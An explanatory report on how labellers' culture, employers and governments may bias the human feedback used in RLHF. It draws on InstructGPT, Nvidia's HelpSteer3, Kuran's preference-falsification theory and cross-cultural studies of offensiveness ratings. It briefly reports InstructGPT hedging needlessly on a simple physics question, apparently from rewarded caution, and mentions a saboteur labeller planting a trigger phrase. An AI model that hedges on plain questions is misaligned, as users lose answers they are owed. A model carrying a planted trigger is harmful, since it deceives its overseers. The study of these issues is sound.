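# How labellers' cultural and political surroundings may bias the human feedback used to train AI

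## How labellers' judgements shape a model, and who the labellers are

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. On its own it makes a poor assistant, so developers usually add a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labellers (research papers also call them annotators, raters or data workers) compare several of the model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they judged better. A labeller's culture, employer or government might influence these judgements and, through them, the model.

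### From a choice to a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Labelling starts with a set of prompts, which are requests such as "write a short story about a bear that goes to the beach". Most of OpenAI's prompts came from its customers, and labellers wrote the rest. Labellers also wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The model then produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a labeller ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair without a tie gives one preference label, a record that the labeller chose one answer over another. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement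 Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes other projects that collect a yes-or-no verdict or a written comment.

The reinforcement learning that follows needs a score for every new answer the model writes, but preference labels only compare existing answers. OpenAI therefore trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers labellers chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model relates the gap between two scores to the probability that a person picks one answer over the other.

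In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving out one refinement, the quantity that training pushes up is

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step began. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and β (0.02 in OpenAI's runs) sets the size of the penalty.

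Labellers take no part in this last step, which OpenAI ran for 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. If the labellers leaned one way on some subject, the reward model can apply that lean to prompts none of them saw. OpenAI tested whether its reward models had merely memorised individual tastes. It split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data, so the reward models mostly picked up something the labellers had in common. But all five groups came from one pool, so the test cannot reveal a lean that the whole pool shares.

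*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, direct preference optimisation, that adjusts the language model without a separate reward model to make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The method still uses preference labels, so the labellers' judgements still shape the model.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened applicants and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including political content. They also ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them at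 least 75% of the time, though they did not apply this cutoff strictly.

The successful candidates agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group that had skipped the screening agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. In both groups, two labellers would disagree on roughly one comparison in four. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so on many pairs the label depended on who happened to get the task.

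The only figures on nationality come from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 labellers returned. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Since 22% of 19 is about four people, the figures give only a rough picture of the team. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of one set of people, who were paid and worked under the researchers' instructions, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

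### Who labels now

Later projects are much larger. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference is an open dataset of about 40,000 compared pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions, while conference slides by Wang and colleagues put the number of countries above 80.

The spread is very uneven, and it differs by type of task:

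| Part of the dataset | Largest shares of labellers |
|---|---|
| General | United States 57.3%, United Kingdom 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | United States 58.9%, United Kingdom 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Thirteen languages other than English | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

Three English-speaking countries supplied 85% of the labellers for general English prompts, where culture can affect judgements most. Egyptians made up 15.4% of the labellers for code but less than 0.05% of those for general prompts. Readers can therefore learn little from the total of 77 countries about whose opinions shaped the answers on topics such as marriage.

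Nvidia had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from −3 to +3. To clean the data, the team kept the three judgements closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was then too subjective or that someone had missed something. This is a reasonable way to remove careless work, but it would also tend to remove the honest judgement of a lone labeller whose background differs from that of the other four. The team had already filtered out prompts and answers containing profanity, harmful content or stereotypes, which is much of the material on which people from different places might be expected to disagree. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement (0.89 on an index where 1 is perfect), but only for the data that remained after these steps.

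Some datasets use no human labellers. In UltraFeedback, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 made the comparisons. But Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors.

Large developers disclose very little about their labellers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly academic scoring of what AI companies make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its latest edition, has 34 indicators on what goes into building a model, including the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who make it, and their pay, location and protections. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each scored at most 3 of the 34, and Mistral and Midjourney scored 0. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of that fall may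 reflect a harder test, since the team left only nine indicators unchanged and tightened several others, but this is a less likely explanation for the near-zero scores on the 34 indicators.

In March 2026 SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, published a map of the supply chain for AI data work, drawn from press reports, union statements and company publications. According to Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary firms for data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour is done in poorer countries. Almost 500 companies are active in collecting and labelling data for AI. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the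 annotation services behind their models. Silva thinks the map is probably incomplete.

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites one market-research firm's estimate that the industry will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034. All of these figures cover data work in general, including the labelling of street scenes for self-driving cars. Nobody outside the industry seems to know how much of that work consists of comparing chatbot answers.

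Labellers also often don't know whom they are working for. Dias (2026) spent a year mapping these platforms and, in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes job listings that gave a nickname for the project but did not name the client. Workers often had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the training materials were confidential. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes an investigation that found Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. This secrecy makes bias harder to study, because researchers would need the confidential materials to tell a labeller's own opinion from an employer's instruction.

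The workforce can also change quickly. Google ended its contract with the labelling firm Appen in 2024 and said the work would go to new suppliers. Arends reports that in April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta stopped working with it there. So two versions of the same product may be trained on the judgements of quite different people, with no public record of the change.

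### Four ways that surroundings enter a label

The phrase "biased labellers" covers at least four different things, which need separate names because they call for different evidence and different remedies.

Labellers can disagree because they hold different values. For example, a user asks whether a grown son should leave his parents' home before he marries. One answer recommends independence, and the other emphasizes duty to family. Labellers in two countries may sincerely prefer different answers.

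Labellers may hide their views. For example, a labeller comparing two summaries of her president's record might think the critical one is more accurate but pick the flattering one, because the platform holds her name and bank details and she does not know who will see her choices.

*Rule-following.* The labelling guidelines, the written rules for what counts as a good answer, require neutrality on abortion. A labeller who would prefer a direct answer follows the guidelines and marks the neutral one as better.

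Selective recruitment can bias feedback even when every label is sincere. For example, a company that wants opinions on answers about land reform might advertise the work in English to graduates with fast internet connections. Farmers would never see the advertisement, so their opinions would be missing from the feedback.

A preference label records which answer won but not why, so it looks the same in all four cases. The remedies differ, however. A promise of anonymity might bring out hidden views, but it would do nothing about different values. New guidelines could reverse the effect of rule-following within a week without changing selective recruitment. The four can also occur together. OpenAI's screening test selectively recruited people who agreed with the researchers, and its detailed instructions then had the same people follow rules.

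InstructGPT offers a small example of how labellers' rule-following may have affected a finished model. When a user asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this sort of hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward "epistemic humility" (admitting uncertainty). They did not test this by training a second model on labels collected without that instruction. There is even less evidence on hidden views, as neither the OpenAI paper nor the Nvidia paper reports checking whether labellers' choices matched what they privately thought.

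### Which questions are exposed

Some questions leave almost no room for a labeller's judgement. A sum has one correct result, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Developers can check such answers automatically instead of asking labellers, as several have done for mathematics, logic and competitive programming. Wang and colleagues point out that human feedback remains necessary where no such check exists, such as when judging whether a story is engaging. Even code leaves a little room for judgement, though of a harmless, rule-following kind. Nvidia, for example, had its labellers assess whether a program had enough comments and kept to established style.

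Questions about politics, religion and offence are at the other extreme. They have no answer key, people's sincere opinions on them vary from place to place, and in some places it is dangerous to state the wrong opinion. Labellers may well treat some factual questions as political too, such as which country a disputed island belongs to.

Questions clearly exposed to cultural or political bias were a minority of what OpenAI's labellers saw. Of the prompts used to train the InstructGPT reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content, 6.9% involved sensitive content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement, and these categories may overlap. Labellers' preferences may also affect answers to the remaining prompts. The pumpkin question was about physics and had a fairly clear answer, but if OpenAI's explanation is right, the model's response still showed a habit that labellers had rewarded elsewhere.

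## What theory says about honest, pressured and instructed labels

Training on preference labels rests on an idea from economics called revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF back to this idea. The economist Timur Kuran has long argued that the idea has a gap. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), he wrote that a man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may have no wish for a new government and may only think it dangerous to stay out of the riot. Similarly, a labeller who clicks on answer B shows that she preferred to click on it, but she may not have thought it the better answer.

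### Kuran's account of preference falsification

Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, distinguishes a private preference, which a person would express if nobody put pressure on her, from a public preference, which she actually conveys to others. It defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). A labeller falsifies her preference if she picks the flattering answer to a question about her president against her own judgement. Skipping the question would be self-censorship, which does not count as falsification. Comparison tasks push people towards falsifying because they usually demand an answer.

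In Kuran's theory, a speaker weighs three kinds of utility. Rasmusen's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* illustrates them with a man who wants policy 30 adopted, on a scale of policies from 0 to 100. His intrinsic utility, the value he puts on the outcome itself, is highest at 30. So is his expressive utility, the satisfaction of speaking his mind. His reputational utility, which depends on how others treat him once he has declared a position, is highest at 70. He declares 30 if he cares little about reputation, and 70 if he doubts that he can affect the outcome and cares little about speaking his mind. Most people in his place would declare something in between.

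The outcome hardly matters to a labeller's decision, because one choice among tens of thousands barely changes the reward model. Labellers also gain less from speaking their minds when they are only filling in a web form. Even a weak concern for reputation, here meaning how an employer or an official would react, could therefore decide which label they choose. *Acceptable Discourse*, a paper on the pressure to voice popular opinions, notes that people who seem to hold the "right" values may receive favourable treatment or a direct material benefit. For a contractor, that benefit might be further work.

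Kuran also gives each person a threshold, the level of public support at which she changes sides. In one of Rasmusen's examples, someone whose private ideal is 20 declares 0 while everyone else supports 59, and switches to 100 once they support 60. Each declaration affects what the next person sees, so a few changes can set off many. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran uses this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone in Eastern Europe. People who hid their dislike of their governments had misled one another about how many felt the same. If a developer had collected labels there a few months earlier, the reward model would have kept rewarding the old public view after the public had dropped it.

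Rasmusen thought the foundations of the theory needed work. He pointed out that many people have no wish to express themselves at all, and that people also conform because they trust others' judgement more than their own, as when a party in a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. A labeller is therefore being sincere if she prefers the official account of a border clash because she thinks the ministry knows more than she does. Kuran himself argued that long silence can turn pretence into belief, since a generation that never hears the objections to an arrangement may come to support it. Promising anonymity would not change labels given for either reason.

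Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, tested the mechanism in a laboratory. They assigned each player a private preference for X or Y, then paid the player more for a public choice that matched it, and more again if many others made the same choice. Everyone began with a preference for X, and over the rounds the experimenters switched the players' preferences to Y. Players did falsify their preferences, though seldom to an extreme degree, and most groups eventually moved to Y. Larger rewards for conformity brought more falsification and a later move to Y, and a few groups kept choosing X after every member preferred Y. The stakes were money and the preferences were artificial, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its size among labellers.

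### When a labeller has reason to falsify

Kuran's theory implies a rough condition for labelling. Let g be how much better the labeller thinks the frank answer is, including any satisfaction she takes in choosing it honestly. Let c be the penalty she expects for choosing it. She will tend to pick the evasive answer when c is larger than g, and c is a product:

c = (chance that someone traces the choice to her) × (chance that they then punish her) × (what the punishment would cost her)

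If any of the three factors is zero, the labeller has nothing to fear. The topic must be sensitive, because nobody punishes a preference between two recipes. Someone must be able to connect the choice with her name, and she must expect a penalty that she would mind. Her incentive depends on her beliefs, so a labeller who wrongly thinks the police read her work has as much reason to falsify her labels as one who is right.

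If a labeller has a 1% chance of being traced and, once traced, a 10% chance of being punished, the overall chance of punishment is one in a thousand. That risk is negligible if the penalty is a reprimand, but perhaps not if it is prison.

### A worked example

The Bradley-Terry model shows what such a penalty does to training. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a labeller chooses A is

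P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. With no gap, each answer wins half the time.

For example, a question about a president's record might have one frank answer and one evasive one. If the frank answer is better by 1 point, sincere labellers choose it 73% of the time. If labellers in the president's own country fear a penalty worth 2 points for choosing it, they behave as if the gap were 1 − 2 = −1 and choose it only 27% of the time.

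The developer then pools everyone's labels. If 30% of them come from pressured people, the frank answer wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 26.9% = 59.2% of comparisons. Training uses the formula in reverse to estimate the gap from this rate, which gives ln(59.2 / 40.8), or about 0.37.

Careless labels do less harm. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that inattentive labellers choose by coin flip and attentive ones choose sincerely. If 30% of the labels were coin flips, the frank answer would win 66.2% of the time and the learned gap would be about 0.67.

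| Labels on the question | Frank answer wins | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 73% | 1.00 |
| 30% random | 66% | 0.67 |
| 30% pressured | 59% | 0.37 |
| Half pressured | 50% | 0 |
| All random | 50% | 0 |
| All pressured | 27% | −1.00 |

Random labels shrink the frank answer's lead but cannot reverse it. Even if nine labels in ten were random, the frank answer would still lead by about 0.09, and the developer could detect that lead by buying more labels. Shared pressure pushes all the labellers it affects in the same direction. Once more than half the labels come from pressured people, the evasive answer scores higher, and more labels from the same mix of people only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

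A company's overall share of pressured labellers can therefore be very misleading. Suppose they supply 2% of all its labels. If the company assigns work at random, the gap on the president question falls only to 0.95. If it sends questions about each country to people who live there, that 2% may include every label on this question, and the gap is −1. Companies have good reason to assign work this way, since a labeller abroad may not know which answer is accurate. Language can have the same effect without any policy, because a prompt in Vietnamese has to go to someone who reads Vietnamese. Hiring emigrants would weaken the link between knowing a country or its language and being under pressure there, though emigrants may differ politically from the people who stayed, and some have relatives at home to worry about.

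### Instructed labels

The same formula applies to an employer's rule. If a company instructs labellers to mark the neutral answer as better and rejects work that breaks this rule, choosing the frank answer carries a penalty. Everyone on the project gets the same guidelines, so a penalty of 2 points would give the result in the last row of the table.

The effect of rules is easier to measure than the effect of fear, because the developer or its contractor wrote the guidelines and knows when they took effect, while nobody keeps a dated record of fear. The developer could collect a second set of labels without the rule and compare the two. Outsiders are worse placed to study this, and Casper and colleagues reported in 2023 that no public research had yet examined how the framing of instructions affects labels. They also warned that labellers who must select text that meets certain constraints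 can come to prefer evasive or empty answers, and that many labellers may make the same mistake.

Guidelines might also protect labellers who answer honestly. If the rule is to choose the more accurate answer whatever its politics, a nervous labeller can say that she was only doing her job. In Kuran's framework, the frank answer would then do less harm to her reputation, because onlookers would attribute the choice to her employer.

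### Why a reward model cannot detect falsified labels

Suppose a developer finds that the frank answer won 27% of comparisons. The labellers may have sincerely thought the evasive answer better by 1 point. Or perhaps they thought the frank answer better by 1 point but feared a penalty of 2, or thought it better by half a point but feared a penalty of 1.5. All three explanations predict the same win rate, so collecting more labels can't distinguish them. The data determine only the true gap minus the penalty. Standard training in effect sets the penalty to zero. Liu and colleagues observe that people in the field widely assume, often without noticing, that labels follow people's true preferences.

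*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) describes a similar loss of information that occurs even when no labeller is afraid. If a user feels tired and cannot concentrate, a labeller who cares most about accuracy, one who wants to refer people to experts and one who wants to reduce patients' anxiety may each choose a different reply. The developer could ask these labellers why, but a labeller who is hiding her view has reason to hide it again when asked to explain.

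The usual quality checks would probably also miss a frightened labeller. Some companies compare a labeller's choices with an expert's, but an expert from the same country may be under the same pressure. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether labellers are consistent with themselves, which should expose those who answer at random but not those who consistently answer out of fear.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward. It proposes comparing the feedback with a reference set of answers whose labels are already known. That works for arithmetic, but for questions about the president's record, someone would first have to decide what an unbiased label is and then find people free to give it.

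A better solution is to change the pressure while keeping the people and the questions the same. A researcher could ask labellers to judge a set of pairs under their own names and a similar set anonymously. If fear affects their answers, their choices should change on the sensitive pairs but not on the dull ones. Survey researchers use related methods to estimate how many people hide their political views.

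### What happens when developers pool different groups

Pooling labels causes problems even when every label is sincere. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input. A labeller's identity, income, mood or instructions can be hidden context. By the same definition, her fear of the authorities can also be hidden context.

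They proved that standard training on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ p(a, b)

Here A is the set of possible answers, |A| is the size of that set, p(a, b) is the probability that a labeller drawn from the pool prefers a to b, and the sum is over every b in A. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, conditions that real projects only approximate.

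The Borda count is close to majority rule but not identical. Suppose three labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and two other labellers rank them B, C, A. Most prefer A to B, but A wins only 60% of its comparisons with the other two answers, while B wins 70% because everyone ranks it above C. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score.

The three who like A can change this by lying. If they claim to rank C above B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with its 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can therefore gain influence over the model by misreporting their preferences. This motive differs from the fear that Kuran's theory describes, which only requires a labeller to care who might see her choice. To lie strategically, she has to care how the model turns out and know something about what the others will say, which seems a lot to expect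 of someone doing hundreds of comparisons for pay.

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions, and a company that asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, so that each loses 1 point by seeing it, while each of the others gains 10. The average user gains 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. But 80% of users prefer not to see the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The same could happen to a religious minority that cares a great deal about a wording that matters little to everyone else. Giving more weight to strong feelings is not obviously safer, however, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn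 that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Hidden context is harmless, they showed, if it amounts to random variation that affects every answer in the same way, because training still ranks the answers by their average value to the labellers. Political pressure doesn't meet this condition because it affects some answers and not others. They also proved that, in general, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average, even from unlimited data. If labellers are frightened, the average would be the wrong target anyway, since it would count their fear as a preference.

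They also built reward models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide spread would indicate hidden context. They tested these on labels that Anthropic had collected under two instructions, one to choose the more helpful answer and the other to choose the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness labels, and 77% with only the harmlessness labels. With both sets combined, the figure fell to 53%, even though the training data didn't indicate that there were two instructions. A developer can therefore sometimes detect that labellers are applying different standards. Finding out why requires other evidence, and if everyone who labels a topic is under the same pressure, there may be no disagreement to detect.

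### How a 2023 review saw labeller bias

The review by Casper and colleagues shows how researchers thought about these problems when RLHF had just become the standard method. It lists unrepresentative selection, harmful opinions and deliberate sabotage under the heading of evaluators who pursue the wrong goals. A saboteur might, for example, reward bad behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. None of these categories covers a labeller who misreports out of fear.

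They cited studies which found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They said the exact cause was unclear, but they saw a clear selection effect in OpenAI's screening test. They also noted Anthropic's report that 68% of the evaluators it hired were white. They classed the selection of evaluators as a tractable problem, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address it.

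Casper and colleagues considered disagreement among labellers a fundamental limitation, because one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. In three well-known projects, labellers agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Training treated the disagreements as noise, which favoured the majority view. Later researchers have tried training on each group's feedback separately, which helps only if the labels within each group are sincere.

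### How often the conditions would hold

Most labelling is uncontroversial, which weakens the argument that pressure distorts labels. Labellers compare summaries, recipes and code, and few of InstructGPT's prompts touched on anything sensitive. There seems to be no published count of how many labelling tasks concern politics, or how many concern politics that could get someone into trouble. Even on a sensitive topic, many pairs will contain two answers that are equally safe to choose.

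Governments also don't normally see the labels. A company holds them, usually in confidence, and an official would have to know that they existed, ask for them and match an account number to a person. The expected penalty for most labellers must therefore be close to zero. Liu and colleagues cite findings of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, and they attribute poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise. Both are better first explanations for an odd label than fear of the police.

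But these points are about how common falsification is across a whole dataset. The worked example shows that falsified labels can be a tiny share of the total and still make up every label on one topic. If the theory is right, the effect should appear on only a few subjects in a few countries, and should be strongest where platforms check labellers' identities and send questions to local people.

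Even there, a learned gap of −1 is a worst case. It assumes that the reward model has no other evidence, but real reward models generalise from one topic to another. Thousands of honest labels that favour frank answers about other presidents might raise the score of a frank answer about this one. Evasiveness that labellers reward on a frightening subject could also spread to subjects they do not fear, as hedging may have spread to InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin.

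## Studies of how people in different countries rate offensive and unsafe text

Researchers can look for differences in values by showing the same text to people in several countries and comparing their ratings. In most of these studies, people judge whether a text is offensive, hateful or unsafe, rather than which of two answers is better. Developers use such ratings to build filters and to train chatbots not to produce abuse, so cultural bias in the ratings can still affect the finished product.

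In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) brought together existing safety datasets that recorded both where the raters came from and their demographics, such as age, gender and ethnicity. Of 1,062 candidate records, 8 qualified. The search terms were only "culture", "dataset" and "safety", so many of the other records were probably not collections of ratings. Even so, eight datasets are limited evidence for products with users all over the world.

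### Separating culture from age, gender and temperament

Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries by the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and a say in public decisions. Countries that are close together on these axes and share a historical or religious background form a cultural zone. Geographic distance matters less. The Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin America zone.

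Where a dataset allowed a choice, the researchers assigned raters to countries by birthplace or longest residence rather than nationality, because people with several nationalities may report whichever one pays the most on labelling platforms.

A plain comparison of average ratings could mislead, since the raters from one zone might happen to be older or unusually strict, or might have received nastier texts. A multilevel model deals with this by splitting each rating into parts:

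rating = β₀ + β_D·D_i + β_C·C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here i is the rater and j is the text. β₀ is a starting level. D_i and C_i are the rater's demographics and cultural zone, and β_D and β_C are the average amounts by which these raise or lower a rating. u_i is how much stricter or more lenient this rater is than others with the same background, and v_j is how offensive people in general find this text. ε_ij is whatever remains, including this rater's particular reaction to this text. For yes-or-no ratings, they used a version of the model that predicts the probability of a yes.

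They fitted the model with and without the culture term. Adding the term improved the fit by more than chance would explain in six of the eight datasets, even with demographics already in the model. The fourth column below gives the share of the remaining variance between raters (the spread of u_i) that cultural zone explains.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Share due to zone | Significant? |
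|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Seriousness of harmful topics | 1,416 | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 2.1% | No |
| CREHate | Hateful posts | 1,039 | 1.1% | Yes |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.1% | Yes |
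| DIVE | Harm in generated images | 636 | None | No |

Culture accounts for 4.6% on average, or 5.1% in models without demographics. Demographics on their own account for about as much (5.2%). CulturalFrames raises the averages for culture, but its result is hard to interpret because people from each culture judged a different set of images. Without it, the 5.1% average falls to about 3.2%.

These percentages also refer only to differences in how strict people are in general. In D3, those differences account for about 22% of the variation in ratings. Cultural zone accounts for about 5% of that 22%, or roughly 1% of the total variation.

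Culture is hard to separate from ethnicity. In DIVE, the zone predicted ratings when used alone but added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender. D3 has the strongest statistical evidence of a cultural effect, but it has no data on ethnicity, so some of that effect may be due to ethnicity.

Saakyan and colleagues then added terms for combinations, such as being a woman in the Confucian zone. These helped only in D3, the one dataset with balanced ages and genders within each zone. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did in English-speaking countries, but 0.28 points less offensive in the Confucian zone. Hiring more women could therefore make a team's ratings stricter in English-speaking countries and more lenient in the Confucian zone.

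### Texts that only one culture would flag

Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many texts a one-sided team would get wrong. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether they score above or below zero on each axis, then looked for texts that raters from exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. A team with nobody from that quadrant would pass such a text as safe.

A quadrant could be included with as few as three raters, so the researchers used probabilities instead of simple majorities. For each text, they estimated the chance that most people in a given quadrant would call it unsafe, and multiplied this by the chances that each of the other quadrants would not. The text counted as culturally sensitive if the product was above 0.5.

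One comment in D3 complained that the Roman Catholic Church was taking decades to "wise up". All five raters from countries with traditional and self-expression values found it offensive, but none of the eight from countries with secular and self-expression values did. These votes give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.002, so the product for these two quadrants is 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98. A developer who pooled the 13 votes would have labelled the comment inoffensive by eight votes to five.

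About 10% of texts were culturally sensitive in this sense, and the share ranged from 3.0% in Severity to 13.9% in DIVE. The paper's conclusion calls this 10% of unsafe items, but the calculation covers all items, including those that nobody minded.

The figure also depends heavily on the cutoff. The average falls from 10% at a cutoff of 0.5 to 3.4% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9. At 0.5, a text can qualify on little evidence, for example if all three raters from one quadrant call it unsafe and only one of three from another does. In D3, any rating above zero counted as unsafe, even if the rater found the text only mildly offensive. Some of the 10% must be chance disagreement between small groups, and the higher cutoffs probably give a better idea of how many texts clearly divide cultures.

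Hiring raters from every quadrant is expensive, and many developers now have language models judge safety instead. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict each quadrant's judgement. They trained two on part of the ratings and only prompted the other two, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On DICES and CREHate, the models beat a rule that calls everything unsafe. They did not reliably beat it on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. The models were small, and the prompted ones ran at a low-effort setting, so larger models might do better.

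Saakyan and colleagues were more hopeful about using models to choose which texts people from several cultures should check. They trained Google's Gemma 3 to distinguish culturally sensitive comments in D3 from ones that every quadrant thought safe. The model scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that balances missed items against false alarms. This was a modest gain over the 0.67 it would have scored by calling every comment sensitive.

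### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) collected the D3 ratings for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, all of whom reported good English, to rate 40 social media comments each. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the differences between regions but did not remove them. This suggests that labelling guidelines can only partly standardise such judgements.

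Average ratings were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), at 0.80, and highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19, followed by Latin America at 1.13. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Raters in China averaged less than 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged more than 1.2. Davani and colleagues thought the low Chinese average might reflect local norms about language or an accident of the sample, since more than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when they excluded China.

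After rating the comments, participants filled in a questionnaire on six moral concerns. Two of these, care (concern about hurting others) and purity (concern about bodily and spiritual degradation), statistically explained part of the regional differences. The evidence is correlational, and a habit of choosing high numbers could raise a person's scores on both the comment ratings and the questionnaire.

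People's own values predicted their ratings better than their country's average values did. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Davani and colleagues found no significant link between a country's average care score and how offensive its raters found the comments, although with 21 countries they could easily have missed one.

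Davani and colleagues also compared each region's majority verdicts with the scores of Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting abusive comments. The scores best matched verdicts from Latin America and the Arab countries, even though the researchers assume that the tool's users are mainly North American websites. They suggest that its training labels may have come largely from workers in poorer countries. If so, those workers' values may have influenced the scores of a tool already in commercial use.

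Davani and colleagues designed their study around two genders because, they explained, collecting other answers is not safe for raters in many countries. They report no test of whether similar worries affected the ratings, for example by leading raters to hide their views.

### The same posts in five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared how people in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Africa label English hate speech. Their dataset, CREHate, has 980 posts from an earlier, mostly American collection and 150 from each of the other four countries. Five people from each country marked every post as hate or not hate, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts.

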